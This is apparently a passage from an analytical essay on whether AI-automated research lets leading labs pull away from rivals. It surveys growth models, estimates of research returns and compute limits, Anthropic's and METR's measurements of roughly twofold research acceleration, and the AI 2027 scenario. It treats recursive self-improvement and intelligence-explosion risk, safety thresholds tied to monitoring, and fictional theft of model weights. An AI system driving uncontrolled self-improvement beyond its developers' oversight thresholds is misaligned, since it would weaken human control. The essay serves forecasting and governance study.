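Sytsma also tested whether a follower could recover after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. One package of measures, such as tight controls on the leader's access to advanced chips, weakened several of the leader's feedback loops at once. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in about 68% of the extreme runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of those with one. The difference mostly reflects the numbers he chose. The package lowered λ by 0.04, which matters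 when λ is slightly negative but makes little difference when it is 0.3 or 0.4.

### Blocs are not companies

Sytsma's leader and follower are whole economies. He based the rate at which deployment spreads on how quickly people adopted smartphones, and the hardware rate on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He measures success by income, and the economies use their higher income to buy more hardware.

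AI companies differ from national economies in ways that could either widen or narrow a leader's advantage. A company can rent chips, so it can turn extra money into computing power more quickly than a national economy can. But a follower can also raise money from investors who expect it to succeed, so lower revenue need not mean fewer chips. Companies in the same country also hire from the same pool of staff and can often buy one another's products, which makes copying easier than between hostile blocs. Applying Sytsma's 51% to OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be a mistake.

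The model may fit the United States and China better, but it still calls for caution. Sytsma leaves out alliances and political responses, and assumes that both blocs can deploy AI reliably and keep it under control. His equations are also linear, so a gap that starts to diverge grows without limit. He notes that if copying became stronger as the gap grew, the divergent cases would be rarer and could end in a very large but finite gap.

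### Whether copying speeds up as much as discovery

Gan and Sytsma build their models differently, but in both, the outcome depends heavily on how much copying speeds up when discovery does. In Gan's equation, if automation speeds up the follower's own research as much as the leader's, the settled capability gap is multiplied by the leader's speed-up divided by the speed-up in copying, regardless of how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. If discovery becomes ten times as fast and copying three times as fast, the capability gap grows 3.3-fold, but a six-month lag falls to two months.

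Neither economist estimates this ratio. Gan keeps δ constant while research accelerates, so copying speeds up only because there is more to copy. This assumption is close to the compounding hypothesis. Sytsma assumes that the follower eventually absorbs three-quarters of the leader's extra progress, but the remaining quarter is still enough to produce an intelligence explosion in his model.

At the other extreme, the companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers laboratories that publish every finding at once, so that copying is instant and none of them can get ahead. The same 18-month takeoff would then stretch to 69 months, because speeding up no longer wins a commercial prize and each laboratory bears all of the added risk. Copying might therefore affect the leader's pace as well as the follower's, whereas in the other models the leader's pace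 doesn't depend on how much rivals copy. Gan notes that real open releases come with a delay and that laboratories keep some research private.

Recent data offer a weak test of whether copying speeds up when the frontier does. Epoch AI's index shows the frontier moving almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. If copying had sped up by the same factor, the average lag of Chinese models should have fallen by nearly half. Epoch instead describes the lag as roughly constant, which suggests that copying did not speed up much and that the gap in capability widened. The open-weight figures are less clear because the gap widened by only about one index point between Epoch's two estimates. The earlier estimate already covers more than a year of the faster pace, so the comparison could easily miss a change.

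The test may also underestimate how easily a developer could copy a rival after automation, when AI systems would do much of the work of reproducing the rival's results.

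## Estimates of research returns and compute limits from past data

How fast rivals would have to copy to keep up depends on how fast the leader makes discoveries. Researchers have tried to work out that speed by using past data to estimate r, the returns to research effort, and whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. Few people do this work, and the studies are less independent than they look. The economist Parker Whitfill co-wrote three of the analyses below, and the main review of the evidence shares two authors with Forethought's papers.

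### Estimating r from past research

To estimate r, researchers need a yearly series for research input and another for software progress. The input series might count the people publishing in a field. The progress series usually tracks how much less computing power it takes, each year, to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If both series grow at steady rates, then

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

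where both rates are logarithmic. If a field doubles its research input every year and triples its efficiency, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI fitted r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using published papers to measure research input. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports wide 90% intervals for these estimates. The interval for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, but those for the other two fields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7. So r could easily be below 1, in which case the leader's progress would fade after automation.

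Chan and 21 co-authors, including people from OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated what the central estimates would mean under full automation. Averaged over the three fields, the estimates imply that the growth rate of software would be proportional to A^0.39, where A is the level of software. Each doubling of A would raise the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is one estimate of the recent doubling time, progress would be ten times as fast as today after nine doublings, or about 17 months.

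The 17-month figure depends heavily on a number other than r. The exponent of 0.39 is the difference between 1.40, which measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and 1.01, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that doubling the workforce less than doubles the pace.

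If we keep r at the same value (1.40/1.01, or about 1.4) and use Forethought's middle value of 0.3 for the gain from a larger workforce, the exponent falls to 0.08. The pace then takes six years and about 40 doublings of efficiency to rise tenfold. That is a trillionfold gain in efficiency, and software may well reach its limits before then. Neither version includes the initial speed-up when AI systems take over the work. With the smaller exponent, that speed-up would affect the size of the leader's gap much more than any later acceleration.

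### Problems with the input and output data

Published papers are a poor measure of research input. A narrow definition of a field leaves out contributions from neighbouring fields, such as residual connections, which language models rely on and which came from computer vision. A broad definition includes people whose work had no effect. Either mistake biases the estimate of r if the group wrongly left out or included grew at a different rate from the rest. Counting staff at AI companies avoids some of this, but headcounts usually include people in sales and operations.

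The data on software progress are no better. Epoch AI collected estimates for pretraining that range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Most estimates of r rely on a figure of threefold a year, which has a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. It also depends on the assumption that every developer has equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. But Ho's own best guess is now tenfold a year. Since r is proportional to the logarithmic growth rate, using tenfold instead of threefold would roughly double r.

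It is also unclear what these series measure. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. But Ho points out that the two designs are not very different, and he thinks much of the gain came from better data, including text that other models generated. DistilBERT, an early example of a small language model trained on another model's output, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

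The calculation for DistilBERT leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. A follower can make this kind of gain by learning from the leader's model, but the leader has no stronger model to learn from. To the extent that distillation explains measured progress, the series measure how fast followers can catch up and overstate how fast a leader can move ahead. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find rapid progress, so distillation can't explain all of it.

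Another part of the gain depends on scale, as it did in the experiment that compared the Transformer with an older design. Extrapolated to 10^23 arithmetic operations, the total gain from modern methods is more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, developers made much of their measured progress by using more compute with a few old ideas, and a larger research workforce would not have produced it. But the experimenters trained no model with more than 10^18 operations, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

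The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a pair of formulas to show why scale matters. Researchers usually write capability as

C = A × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms then raise capability without limit. In an extreme version of scale dependence,

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T, so a developer that stopped adding training compute would get stuck at T², however many automated researchers it had. Nobody thinks this extreme version is exactly right, but the closer it is to the truth, the more past estimates of r overstate what a developer could do with a fixed stock of chips.

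In Ho's revisions, faster measured progress raises r, while scale dependence lowers it. He concluded that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had thought, but he still gives about a 15% chance to software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year. If that progress were steady, a three-month lead would become an 18-fold gap.

### Whether experiments need more compute as models grow

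Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is high, a developer can make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run, but when σ is zero, extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive the conditions required for software progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

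| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for acceleration | With r between 1.2 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 | Progress accelerates |
| σ equal to 1 | r above 1 divided by labour's share of research spending | Progress fades if labour's share is a third, since r must exceed 3 |
| σ below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves | Progress almost certainly fades |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, and we used that share in the middle row. The condition in the last row is very demanding, because if ideas got easier to find in this way, a fixed team of human researchers would already make faster and faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

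The estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute can replace researchers, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as expected if it can easily replace researchers. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6% more research compute per employee, which puts σ at 2.58, well above 1.

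Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. They made this change because frontier models grew enormously over the same decade, so a test at close to full size took more compute every year. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than the cost of a researcher. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero.

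Better algorithms would not remove this limit. They reduce the compute needed for frontier training runs and for experiments in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments that fit on the chips stays the same.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. An error of the same size in every year would not change σ, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would.

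Whitfill and Wu write that all their checks gave the same pattern, but one check supports it less clearly. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That is about what we would expect if σ were 1, in which case r would have to exceed 3 (the middle row of the table).

The data aren't enough to determine which definition of an experiment is correct. The first has better data behind it. But taking account of the size of training runs completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the first definition were correct.

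The underlying question is how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers have long used small training runs to predict the performance of larger ones, but Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and bad at large scale. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the ability to extrapolate from small runs affects whether progress accelerates only if automated researchers keep getting better at it.

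### How strong the loop is now

Chan and colleagues' calculation starts from full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether today's AI systems, which still work alongside people, already speed up research enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and they multiply three quantities to test for it:

(returns to research effort) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

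They set the first, returns to research, to 1 because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural log scale). With returns of 1, research effort must also grow 2.7-fold over those 6.5 points to keep progress from slowing as ideas get harder to find. That is about 15% more research effort per point.

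Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made research 15% more productive. Nobody has measured that gain, so the economists used the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If the benefit in February 2025 was close to zero, productivity rose by about 9% per point.

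Even 9% is probably too high. The economists think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit. Engineering is also only part of research, so a fourfold gain in engineering raises total research output by less than fourfold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the economists expect the gain per point to be rising.

The result is also sensitive to the returns to research effort. The table recalculates the threshold with other values from this section.

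| Returns to research effort | Gain per index point needed | Does 9% meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% | No |
| 1.2 (lowest central estimate for the three fields) | 13% | No |
| 1.9 (highest central estimate) | 8% | Just |
| 2.1 (software efficiency rising tenfold a year, research input threefold) | 7% | Yes |

So the conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining depends on choices that other researchers would make differently. Two of the economists, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They are least certain about how much greater capability speeds up the search for better algorithms, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

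The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In September 2026 he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' numbers. Their formula gives his figure if research effort rose only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over those 16 index points, rather than fourfold. That is plausible, because technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 put their own gains from AI at 1.4- to 2-fold, and people tend to overestimate such gains. Naam also relies on OpenAI's records of its models at work, in which they manage much shorter stretches of research without help than benchmark results suggest.

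Naam, Chan and Cunningham all think the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, but they disagree about how it will develop. Naam expects AI systems to improve themselves autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the point where the loop sustains itself.

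With full automation, and if experiments were no obstacle, the condition would be that r is above 1, as in the growth equations. Cunningham and colleagues' value of exactly 1 is the borderline case, and Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is very close to 1.

A loop above the threshold might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and automated researchers make one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, because the other process costs as much as before. A leader that went through such a spurt three months before its rival would be at most twice as efficient as the rival, which would catch up when it made the same improvement.

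### When one developer has three times as many chips

A compute limit slows the leader down, which keeps gaps small. But it also makes a developer's position depend on how many chips it has, and rivals can't copy chips.

Suppose two developers fully automate their research on the same day with identical software, but one has three times as much computing power for both research and training. Neither copies the other, and r is 1, so each keeps a steady pace. Using Forethought's middle value of 0.3 again, the developer with more computing power is about 1.4 times as fast.

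| | Thinking can replace experiments | Experiments set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed speed-up for the larger developer | 10-fold | 2-fold |
| Doublings of software efficiency in a year, larger developer | 20 | 4 |
| Doublings in a year, smaller developer | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| Gap in software efficiency after a year | 49-fold | 2.2-fold |

The compute limit makes the software gap much smaller, but it also takes away the smaller developer's best way of overtaking. In the first column, software that is three times as efficient lets the smaller developer run as many AI researchers as its rival. That is 1.6 doublings, so a software lead of about a month would make up for the whole difference in chips. In the second column, a better algorithm doesn't let the smaller developer run more experiments relative to the size of its models, so it could match its rival's number of near-frontier experiments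 only by training models a third of the size.

Copying would close the software gap in either column, but the larger developer would still train its models with three times as much compute. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that would add about 7 points on the Epoch index, equal to nearly six months of progress at the recent pace. The gain would be bigger if algorithms worked better at larger scales. In the extreme formula, where capability stops at T², three times the training compute gives nine times the capability.

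The smaller developer could buy more chips, but better software doesn't shorten the time this takes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, a developer with a third of its rival's capacity would need about 11 months to reach the rival's current level, and it would catch up only if it added chips faster than its rival did.

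Cunningham and colleagues warn that a self-sustaining acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill between AI companies into large differences in capability. Their model has only one developer, so it can't be used to estimate how large those differences would be. A tight compute limit would make a large gap less likely between OpenAI and Anthropic, which have similar resources.

The same limit would be bad for a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's training compute. Even with identical software, it would be about 15 index points behind, or a year of progress. The best Chinese models are now closer to the leader than that, which suggests that distillation and targeted benchmark training are hiding part of the effect of having fewer chips. If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, the gap could widen towards 15 points even if compute limits kept everyone's research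 slow.

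## What partly automated laboratories show so far

The data behind the estimates of r come almost entirely from years when people did the research. AI began to take over some of that work at the leading companies in 2025 and 2026, so those years are an early test. If automation speeds up research, progress should have accelerated as AI did more of the work. If small leads compound, the developers that automated most should also have started to pull away from the others.

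Anthropic, which let outside researchers examine its internal data, seems to have sped up, probably to about twice its earlier pace. But public scores don't show it pulling away from its closest rivals.

### How much of the research AI does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic rates its research work by how much of it Claude does. The share that Claude "led", meaning it did the work while people supervised, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Eastmoney's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026), over 90% of tasks involved at least collaboration between people and AI, but Claude did not work fully on its own in any part of the research that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so some of the rise could come from how the models rate the work.

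Anthropic's figures for code are more dramatic. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its main codebase before February 2025, and over 80% in May 2026. Tom's Hardware also reports two internal tests. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a recurring test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. Nobody has audited these numbers, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

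Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before 2025. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the gain by assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a strong one, since AI models can easily produce long code.

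OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how AI was driving the company's research and claimed that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI's agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. This figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, which may include work that no researcher would have thought worth doing by hand.

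These figures suggest that automation rose steeply at both companies, but they can't show which company automated more, because a share of work led, a share of code and a ratio of workdays can't be compared directly.

### How much faster the research goes

Staff estimates of their own productivity have climbed quickly since Anthropic's engineers reported their fourfold gain. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October 2026, staff using the best internal model estimated a gain of about twelvefold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

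METR treats those polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already found problems with Anthropic's surveys when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It asked for a bigger sample and different framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

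The surveys probably overstate the gain from AI, but an experiment by METR (2026) probably understates it. The experiment randomly assigns whether developers do each task with or without AI. By February 2026, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore misses tasks where AI helps most, and METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound.

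AI progress depends on chips for experiments as well as on staff productivity, so it speeds up by less than productivity does. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace, and cites a model from the AI Futures Project that gives a figure of about eight. Forethought's middle value for the gain from a larger workforce implies about ten. The Redwood essay also questions the claim that Anthropic's staff became four times as productive.

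In August 2026, Anthropic's official position was that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress. Its safety policy sets a threshold at that doubling, or two years' worth of progress in one, and the company had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time it was reached. Anthropic's and METR's estimates changed quickly over the next three months.

| Date (2026) | Source of the estimate | Speed-up at Anthropic |
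|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Significant, but below twofold |
| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below twofold |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5-fold |
| Before METR's report | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7-fold |
| 5 November | METR | 1.9-fold on benchmarks, about twofold overall |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
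| 10 November | Anthropic's filing to investors | Threshold met, judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

In August, Anthropic was already less sure than it sounded. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests were saturating. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private report said that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

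The last two rows can both be true, although they look contradictory, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The system card covers one model, whereas the filing covers where Anthropic expects its research to go.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on output is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

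METR used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, including scores for three unreleased models. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, which had been the leading alternative explanation, did not cause the change. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned in May that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large, unrepeatable jump in compute. The later internal models make a one-off jump less likely.

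METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold. By the conversions from Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, that would require staff to work about 3.5 to 5 times as fast, well below the twelvefold gain that staff reported. METR is much less sure what started the acceleration. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted.

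There are several reasons to discount the result. The index covers tasks with clear goals and easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveat that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI links an earlier speed-up, in April 2024, to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. That was long before AI did much research, so a new training method can evidently double the pace without automation.

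Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public has METR's judgement, made with unusual access, and a benchmark trend that supports a speed-up but doesn't show its cause. I think it is much more likely than not that AI is now substantially speeding up Anthropic's research, but the factor could as easily be 1.3 as 2.

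### Whether rivals have fallen behind

If Anthropic had run at 1.9 times the old pace for a year while OpenAI stayed at the old pace, Anthropic would have gained over 13 points relative to OpenAI on Epoch's scale, or about 11 months of progress. The two were almost level in August and September 2026, so Anthropic would have to have started nearly a year behind, which is implausible. Either OpenAI sped up too, or much of Anthropic's gain is in models that it has not released.

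Both are probably partly true. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that nothing had changed apart from a jump at Mythos. Epoch's record score for public models supports that reading, since it rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or 15 points a year, the same rate as before. Anthropic's scores could rise faster without changing that record because OpenAI held it for most of the period, so Anthropic's faster progress first brought it level with OpenAI.

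METR found a related difference, with the acceleration falling from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offers two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If the difference were real, and Anthropic's scale resembled Epoch's, Anthropic would be gaining about 7 points a year on the general trend. This is the closest thing to evidence that a more automated developer is pulling ahead, but METR itself doesn't take the comparison at face value.

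Google is a counterexample. Its reported automation is lower, with AI generating 50% of new code (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). By August 2026 it was more than six months behind on Epoch's index. Yet in November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The two indices differ, and Google could have been developing the model for a long time. Still, a large developer that had fallen well behind returned to the top group while its rivals were automating quickly.

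The Arena leaderboard also shows a close race. In March 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) found the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 rating points of one another. The 22 points between Anthropic and OpenAI mean that voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. The best open-weight model went from 0.5% below the best closed model in August 2024 to 3.3% below in March 2026. That fits the compounding hypothesis, but the gap had almost closed by August 2024, so some widening was likely anyway. Epoch's index shows only a slight widening.

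Other things changed along with automation. Companies with growing revenue could buy more chips, and Anthropic's revenue grew especially fast. METR's finding about compute concerns Anthropic's growth over time, so it doesn't rule out chips as a reason for the differences between companies. Release dates also matter more now, because at twice the old pace, a company that keeps a model private for three months hides about 7 points of progress instead of 4.

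The companies also disclose very different things. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects, because benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Several of the measures would help in comparing developers:

- the number of researchers each company employs
- how it divides its computing power between uses
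- the share of its research budget that goes to capital instead of staff
- how researchers spend their time

Outsiders could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources. For sensitive measures, the paper recommends confidential reporting to governments, perhaps with industry-wide totals published. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide any difference between the leader and its rivals. Anthropic has published three measures, which cover AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of compute. They would be much more informative if OpenAI and Google reported the same ones.

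Anthropic's redactions are evidence about diffusion. The company told METR that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". So Anthropic thinks rivals could copy those causes if they knew them, and it is trying to keep them secret, but rivals now know that a doubling is possible.

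Most of the older ways that knowledge spreads between developers remain, though. METR found that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and does not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. People still know how the work gets done and can take that knowledge to another employer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint inside the company. Close competition in 2026 therefore shows that partial automation leaves rivals close, but it is much weaker evidence about a laboratory that needs almost no human researchers.

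### What the 2026 pauses can show

If one company paused while its rivals continued, the rate at which they closed in should give a better estimate of their catch-up time than a comparison of trends. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic expects that a halt by one company would change who leads without achieving anything wider, and says it would slow down only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but Amodei doesn't say how much.

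Some companies paused parts of their training in 2026, but only for weeks. A rival working at the old pace gains about 1.25 points a month on a leader that stops completely. The 90% intervals around the top two scores in August were about three points either way, so if the errors are independent, a gap of less than about 4.4 points could easily be noise. A complete stop would therefore have to last about three and a half months to show up reliably in the scores, or just under two months if the rival were moving twice as fast.

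Partial pauses are even harder to detect. A company that has finished several models in advance can stop training and still release record-setting models for months. Public scores therefore can't show whether any rival narrowed the gap during the 2026 pauses, and the lack of a visible change is not evidence that pauses do little to reduce a developer's lead.

Calls for a general slowdown had no visible effect either. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown in early September. Amodei followed with his own call on 12 September. METR found Anthropic still moving at about twice its old pace in October.

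### When the hypotheses would come apart

If everyone's pace doubles, the compounding hypothesis predicts that every capability gap doubles, while the persistence hypothesis predicts that the gaps stay the same. The difference between the two predictions depends on the length of the initial lead.

The table uses a baseline of 15 points a year and counts the hypotheses as visibly different when their predicted gaps differ by 4.4 points. The staff-speed column uses conversions from Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and Forethought. The last column gives the smallest share of tasks that AI would have to do, based on Tadepalli's main case, in which the tasks left to people limit total output.

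| Time lead | Gap if it persists (points) | Gap if the pace doubles and leads compound (points) | Pace needed to tell them apart | Gain in staff speed needed | Smallest share of tasks done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (the top two) | 1.25 | 2.5 | 4.5-fold | 30- to 150-fold | 75–85% |
| 3 months | 3.75 | 7.5 | 2.2-fold | 6- to 13-fold | 50–65% |
| 6 months (Chinese and open-weight developers) | 7.5 | 15 | 1.6-fold | 3- to 5-fold | 35–50% |

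Both hypotheses predict the near-tie between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. When the lead is a month, even doubling the pace of research would change the gap by only about a point, so their closeness is almost no evidence for either hypothesis. It would become informative only if research ran four or five times as fast.

Even a twofold speed-up is enough for the hypotheses to predict different gaps for developers six months behind. If leads compound, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models should grow from about 8 points towards 15 as the faster models reach the public. It had not grown by August 2026, when Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind. That slightly favours persistence, but the public frontier had not sped up by then, and followers only had to keep pace with publicly available models. Releases over the six months or so after November 2026 will be a fairer test, provided Anthropic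 releases the models on which METR's estimate is based.

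## What forecasters, researchers and companies expect

Releases in 2027 may show whether faster research widens the gap between the leading AI developers and those behind them. Some forecasters, AI researchers and companies have already said what they expect, and the reasons they give are often more useful than their numerical estimates.

### Lags and gaps in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tell the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI takes over OpenBrain's research. They call the story roughly their median guess, and think events could plausibly run about five times faster or slower.

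AI 2027 describes automation with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would if its staff worked without AI. The last column of the table adds up OpenBrain's progress over each lag in the story, using the lowest and highest multipliers consistent with the story.

| Date in the story | Follower | Lag | OpenBrain's multiplier during the lag | Gap, in months of algorithmic progress without AI |
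|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | DeepCent | about 6 months | 1 to 1.5 | 6 to 9 |
| July 2027 | Other American companies | just over 6 months | 3 to 10 or more | at least 28 |
| August 2027 | DeepCent | 2 months | 10 to 25 | 20 to 50 |
| September 2027 | DeepCent | 2 months | 10 to 50 | 35 to 75 |

In AI 2027, DeepCent's lag falls by two-thirds while its gap grows roughly four- to twelvefold. In Gan's takeoff, the follower's lag also shrank while the leader pulled away. The multipliers in AI 2027 cover only algorithms. AI 2027 assumes that chips supply about half of normal progress and don't arrive any faster, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up AI progress as a whole only about fivefold.

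In the scenario AI 2027, the Chinese company DeepCent comes within two months of the leading American company, OpenBrain, through theft. Chinese spies steal the parameters of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027, and one of them passes on research secrets until August. The other American companies get no stolen model, and by July their new products only approach the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January. DeepCent starts far behind but ends up closer to OpenBrain than some companies that started near the front, and ordinary copying helps neither DeepCent nor those companies much.

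*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain becomes "more likely to lengthen than shorten". DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%, and works at about half the pace. It has also lost its last spy, and new export controls limit its supply of chips.

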